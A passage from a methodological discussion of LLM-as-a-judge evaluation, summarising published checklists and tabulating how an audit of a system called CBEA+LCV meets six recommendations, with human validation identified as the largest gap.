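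Researchers have also proposed checklists. The one by Chehbouni and colleagues has 45 questions, including what harm a wrong result could do and whether the report shows results that haven't been averaged together. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* recommends that authors state whether the model evaluated other models' outputs or labelled text from elsewhere. The shortest list is in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web pages cited by AI search tools. It accepts a judge as "a measured instrument, not as an unexamined source of truth", and makes six recommendations that apply equally well to a fidelity audit.

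| Recommendation | In the audit of CBEA+LCV |
|---|---|
| Use a judge from a different model family than the writer | Apparently done |
| Hide which system produced each output | Done |
| Randomise the order of the outputs | Not stated |
| Validate each scored dimension on a varied human sample | Not done |
| Report agreement, error rates and patterns of disagreement | Agreement between the two judges only |
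| Keep a measure that doesn't depend on a judge | Done, with the automatic checks |

Human validation is the largest of these gaps. If three people each picked a winner in all 90 cases, they would make 270 selections. They would also need to score the outputs to validate the six rubric dimensions.
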